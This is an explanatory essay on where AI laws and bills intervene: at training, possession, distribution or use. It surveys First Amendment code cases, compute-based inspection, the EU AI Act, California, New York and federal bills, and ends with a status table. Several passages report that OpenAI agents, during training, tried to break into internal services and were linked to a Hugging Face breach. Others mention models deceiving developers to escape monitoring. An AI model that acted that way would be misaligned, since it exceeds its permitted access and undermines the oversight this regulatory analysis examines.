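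The court did not decide whether the gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had published many kinds of file, from plain text about gun law to models ready for a printer, and had not explained which were which or how people used them. It declined the trial judge's invitation to add these facts. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, calls the decision "a new test and a new obstacle", while Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

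The Supreme Court may still take up the dispute. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition that the appeal courts now disagree, and asks whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By December 2 the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

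These cases matter more for publishing AI models than for training them. A law that required permission to publish weights would resemble the licensing requirement in *Bernstein*, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. Weights are less readable than source code, but researchers exchange them to study how models work, so a developer could probably show some expressive use. The government would then have to defend the rule under intermediate scrutiny, as it did successfully in *Corley*.

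A company that trains a model is mostly giving instructions to its own computers, and under *Corley* such instructions are not speech. If large training runs were limited, everyone could still describe the method, publish the program and criticise the limit. The company could answer that the government can suppress speech by restricting the means of producing it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and in 2011 it remarked that creating information is speech, although Krause read that remark as no part of the decision. These arguments would be strong against a law that forbade training on particular ideas, but they are weaker against a limit based only on the number of operations. Such a limit would apply whatever the model outputs, much as a fire regulation applies to a printing works whatever it prints.

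So the First Amendment somewhat strengthens the case for regulating making, and it causes the most difficulty for proposals to let companies train what they like and control only publication.

The New Jersey statute also avoids the weakness of a purpose test, because it covers any file that can program a printer to make a gun, whatever else the file can do. Krause found this wording clear enough to be fair. The police can test a file by trying to print the gun. A law against distributing models that can perform a certain attack could use the same wording, but testers would find it much harder to prove that a model can't perform the attack than that it can.

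### What an inspector could see

A large training run is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 32,000 H100s. With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, the electricity company knows how much power it uses, and the chip supplier knows how many chips it delivered. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider also knows who is paying and for how long.

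None of this shows what the chips are doing. The same building could be training a frontier model, forecasting the weather or answering customers' questions. Electricity use gives a clue, because thousands of chips in a pretraining run tend to work and pause together, while a public service gets busier and quieter with the time of day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, as it does for customers. A developer can also spread a run over several sites, so a regulator who looks at one building at a time could miss it.

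To learn more, inspectors need access to the building and the computers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would choose some chips, read their snapshots and repeat parts of the computation to check that the recorded training produces those weights. They could then tell how much computation went into a model without having watched the run, but not whether the model was dangerous. The method also depends on knowing where the chips are, because a developer could train a model on chips it had kept secret.

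Explosives makers were easier to inspect than AI developers are, because a British inspector could walk into a licensed factory. But a frontier developer is still easier to spot than someone running open weights at home. As long as making a model takes a large building, breaches of a rule on making are easier to detect than breaches of a rule on use.

Borders reduce that advantage. Customs officers can stop a lorry full of explosives, but a company could train its model in a country without a licensing law and send the weights home in an afternoon. A country can apply its law to its own companies wherever they work. Britain's new offence on image generators, for example, will cover British nationals and companies abroad. A country could also forbid companies to run an unlicensed model at home, but then the rule on making would need the support of a rule on use. Neither measure binds a foreign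 developer that stays abroad. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments might instead warn one another before large training runs, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement required the American and Soviet navies to do before dangerous manoeuvres.

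## At which stage AI laws and bills intervene

In early December 2026, a company could start a frontier training run in Europe or the United States without needing permission, though it might have to notify an authority or publish its safety plans. Several American bills would go further, and one would halt such runs, but Congress had passed none of them. Any bills still not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

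### The European Union

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. A provider may therefore have to give notice before it starts training, but it does not have to wait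 for an answer.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The provider must also assess risks that come from developing the model. But Article 2 leaves research, testing and development outside the Act until somebody puts the model on the market or into service, and it exempts models built only for scientific research. Together, these provisions seem to mean that a company selling a model in Europe is responsible for the risks of developing it, while a company that never sells or deploys its model has none of these duties. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so the duties probably did not cover it.

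Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's strongest powers are over sales, and the Act does not expressly let it stop a training run.

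An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since December 2. The Act's prohibitions generally cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it, but not building it. Britain's section 72 will apply at an earlier stage, to making image generators for child sexual abuse material.

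### California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers before they trained a covered model. They would have had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model or using it for ordinary work, they would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. No official would have had to approve the plan, so even this bill would not have created a licensing system. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

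A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's list of things to do before training.

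It does, however, cover a finished model that the developer has not released. The framework has to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's controls. About every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

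Under SB 53's duty to report incidents, a loss of control counts as a *critical safety incident* only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach of Hugging Face injured nobody. The duty also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless the developer designed a test to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a hacking test fits this exception, so California may have had no right to a report on the most serious known incident of the year.

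New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than SB 53 by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version they later agreed on with Governor Hochul dropped this ban and mostly followed California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Its main duties begin on January 1, 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as frontier-safety statutes that the bill would override.

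Colorado has shifted its AI regulation toward use. Its 2024 law required both developers and users of high-risk AI systems to manage risks and assess the systems' effects. xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The new law, SB 189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is mainly about telling people when AI has influenced an important decision about them and letting them request a human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained that the replacement had removed many safety and testing requirements.

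### What the White House and the Commerce Department did

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks frontier developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before wider release, but it does not limit training. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which the White House shelved in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. The order is formally voluntary, though Ball thinks it works as a licensing system for release.

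The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model by legal order. It relied on export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. But it restricted distribution only after Anthropic had finished the models, and it gave so few specifics that other developers could learn little from it.

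In the White House accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described the signing as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord sets requirements for companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would, but nobody can enforce them in court.

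### Who may regulate development

Lawmakers have also proposed using the distinction between making and use to divide power between the federal government and the states. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but would still have let them regulate deployment. Texas, for instance, could have restricted how an employer used a model to choose staff, but not how OpenAI trained it.

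The draft would have put federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and given CAISI $100 million a year. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to a three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The growth rates in METR's and Epoch AI's data support his point. The industry answers that companies can't easily obey 50 sets of rules. This objection is stronger against state rules on development than against rules on use, because a developer trains one model for the whole country but can adjust a service for each state.

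aicentral concluded in June that Washington and the states had arrived at the same policy, which was to regulate how people use AI and leave its construction to the builders. That was a fair reading of the June documents. Six weeks later the same two legislators introduced a bill that would let the government suspend the development of a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A *very large* one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. This is close to the mixed trigger that critics of Ball and Ramakrishnan might want, since a small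 company with a powerful model would still have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the government about critical incidents.

Large developers would write and publish a safety framework, much as in California, but it would have to meet federal minimum requirements. They would also pay for an outside audit each year. Very large developers would hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. It would report at least every six months, could see unredacted records, and would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. It would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a standard that gives an evaluator wide discretion when estimates of the risk differ as much as Hubinger's and Ng's.

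Two provisions apply directly to making. Under section 4(k), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, with nothing about the model, and the bill does not make filing depend on an official's approval. The requirement is therefore closer to the registration of a Victorian gunpowder shop than to the licensing of a factory. The penalty for ignoring it is $10,000 a day. A developer that did so throughout a 90-day training run costing $100 million would owe $900,000, less than 1 percent of the run's cost.

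Section 8 is much stronger. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment after finding in writing that the model presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying it could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so Commerce could not repeat what it did to Anthropic in June if it feared an imminent catastrophe.

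Such an order requires a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In May, when OpenAI's agents were trying to break into its internal services during training, the Secretary would have struggled to find such a risk even if he had known about the attempts. The power suits cases where somebody has already discovered something alarming. It would do little to make anyone look for such problems, which is the purpose of the audits and incident reports.

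The bill's reporting rules improve on California's. A loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights would count as a critical incident whether or not anybody was hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so it would probably have had to report by July 23, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

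The bill's compute threshold is less well designed. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill requires a new Under Secretary to review the thresholds every two years and take more efficient methods into account, but it allows that official only to raise them. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell below 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the models that had that ability.

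The sponsors no longer agree on the bill. The original version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, but left them free to regulate users and deployers. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, though she had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

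Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the summer's AI legislation before January 3. After that date Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could then pass a stricter version, but they would be well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump.

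### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day in July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill about stopping a model that is already running. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

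It is not entirely clear when the Secretary could act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", while *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the power arises when a deployed model causes such harm. On the second reading, the Secretary could not act until the harm had occurred, and could not act against a model still in training or used only inside the company. On either reading, the duty would do little about models whose weights have been published.

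### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one of these measures that would make it a crime to build a type of AI system. They announced it on September 3 and narrowed the definition before introducing it on September 23. The first summary also covered systems that only matched human performance, but the sponsors' later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only those that exceed it across most domains. The alternative definition, a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, is still hard to apply before training.

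The pause is much easier to apply. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU uses almost the same number to decide who must send a notice and carry out extra safety work. The American bill would forbid crossing it until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took more computation than that, so the pause would stop developers from making new models of a size that has been common for years. It would apply whether or not a particular model was dangerous.

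After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, much as a bank needs a charter to operate. Each model would also need approval before deployment, as medicines do before sale. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

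People who broke the rules, even recklessly, could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist. Sanders and Casar call the prison term similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The nuclear penalty is harsher. Since 2004 the Atomic Energy Act has set a minimum of 25 years for breaking its ban on private nuclear weapons. But it is much easier to tell whether someone has built a bomb than whether a model exceeds people across most domains, and an unclear offence with a long sentence may deter much lawful research.

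Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it was still in committee in early November.

### Controlling the inputs

In March Sanders had proposed to act one stage earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. A 20-megawatt site could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days, so the threshold is low enough to cover large training runs.

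The bill would not stop anyone from training a model on chips already installed, but it would block data centres meant only for answering customers' questions. It is partly meant to force Congress to act, because the moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws to require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's profits with workers, and protect communities from higher electricity bills. Sanders was thus using control of an input, data centres, to obtain rules on the release of AI products, along with other measures that have little to do with safety.

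The United States already restricts one input, advanced AI chips, but only for foreign developers, through controls on exports, especially to China. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. It also added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping to supply such chips to China, to its list of restricted firms. But Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, none of which had yet shipped. Democrats and Republicans now want tighter limits in the annual defence bill.

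### How far binding law reaches training

Binding laws on frontier AI regulate training mainly through paperwork and security. The EU requires notice and an assessment of risks that arise during development, but only if the model will be sold. California requires developers to describe how they guard unreleased weights and use their models internally. Both let developers set much of the standard. California can punish a company for breaking the company's own framework, but does not set the level of safety the framework must reach. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a regulator set minimum requirements and an outsider judge the results.

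No AI law in force in either place gives an official an express power to stop a training run because the model looks dangerous. By that measure, AI developers have more freedom than gunpowder makers have had in Britain since 1875. Companies that want to sell their models have less freedom than this suggests, because the Commission can keep a model off the European market and a developer has little reason to spend $100 million on a model it can't sell. Companies have the most freedom with models they keep to themselves, which are also the ones they would use for recursive self-improvement.

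These laws have almost no enforcement record to judge them by. As of early December, neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty against a frontier developer under them. Companies may be complying, or the laws may just be new; the Commission had held its powers for four months. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed any this summer, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. The strongest action against a frontier model was under export law, which Congress did not write to regulate such models.

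| Instrument | Earliest stage it would reach | What it does there | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Making, if the model goes on the market | Notice, risk assessment, security | In force; fines possible since August |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery | Distribution | Ban | Applies since December 2 |
| California SB 1047 | Before making | Safety plan, security, means of shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
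| California SB 53, with related laws in New York and Illinois | Possession and internal use | Published framework, reports | California's in force; New York's main duties start January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 189 | Use | Disclosure, human review | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| June executive order | Before distribution | Early access for the government | Voluntary |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Distribution | Suspension of access | Lifted |
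| Great American AI Act | Making | Bar on state laws for three years, some federal duties | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Making | Registration, emergency suspension | Before the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use | Means of shutdown, emergency orders | Introduced in July |
| White House accord | The company as a whole | Internal controls, outside auditor | Voluntary |
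| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Making | Ban, pause, then charters | Not passed; in committee in November |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | Inputs | Halt to construction | Not passed; sent to committee in March |
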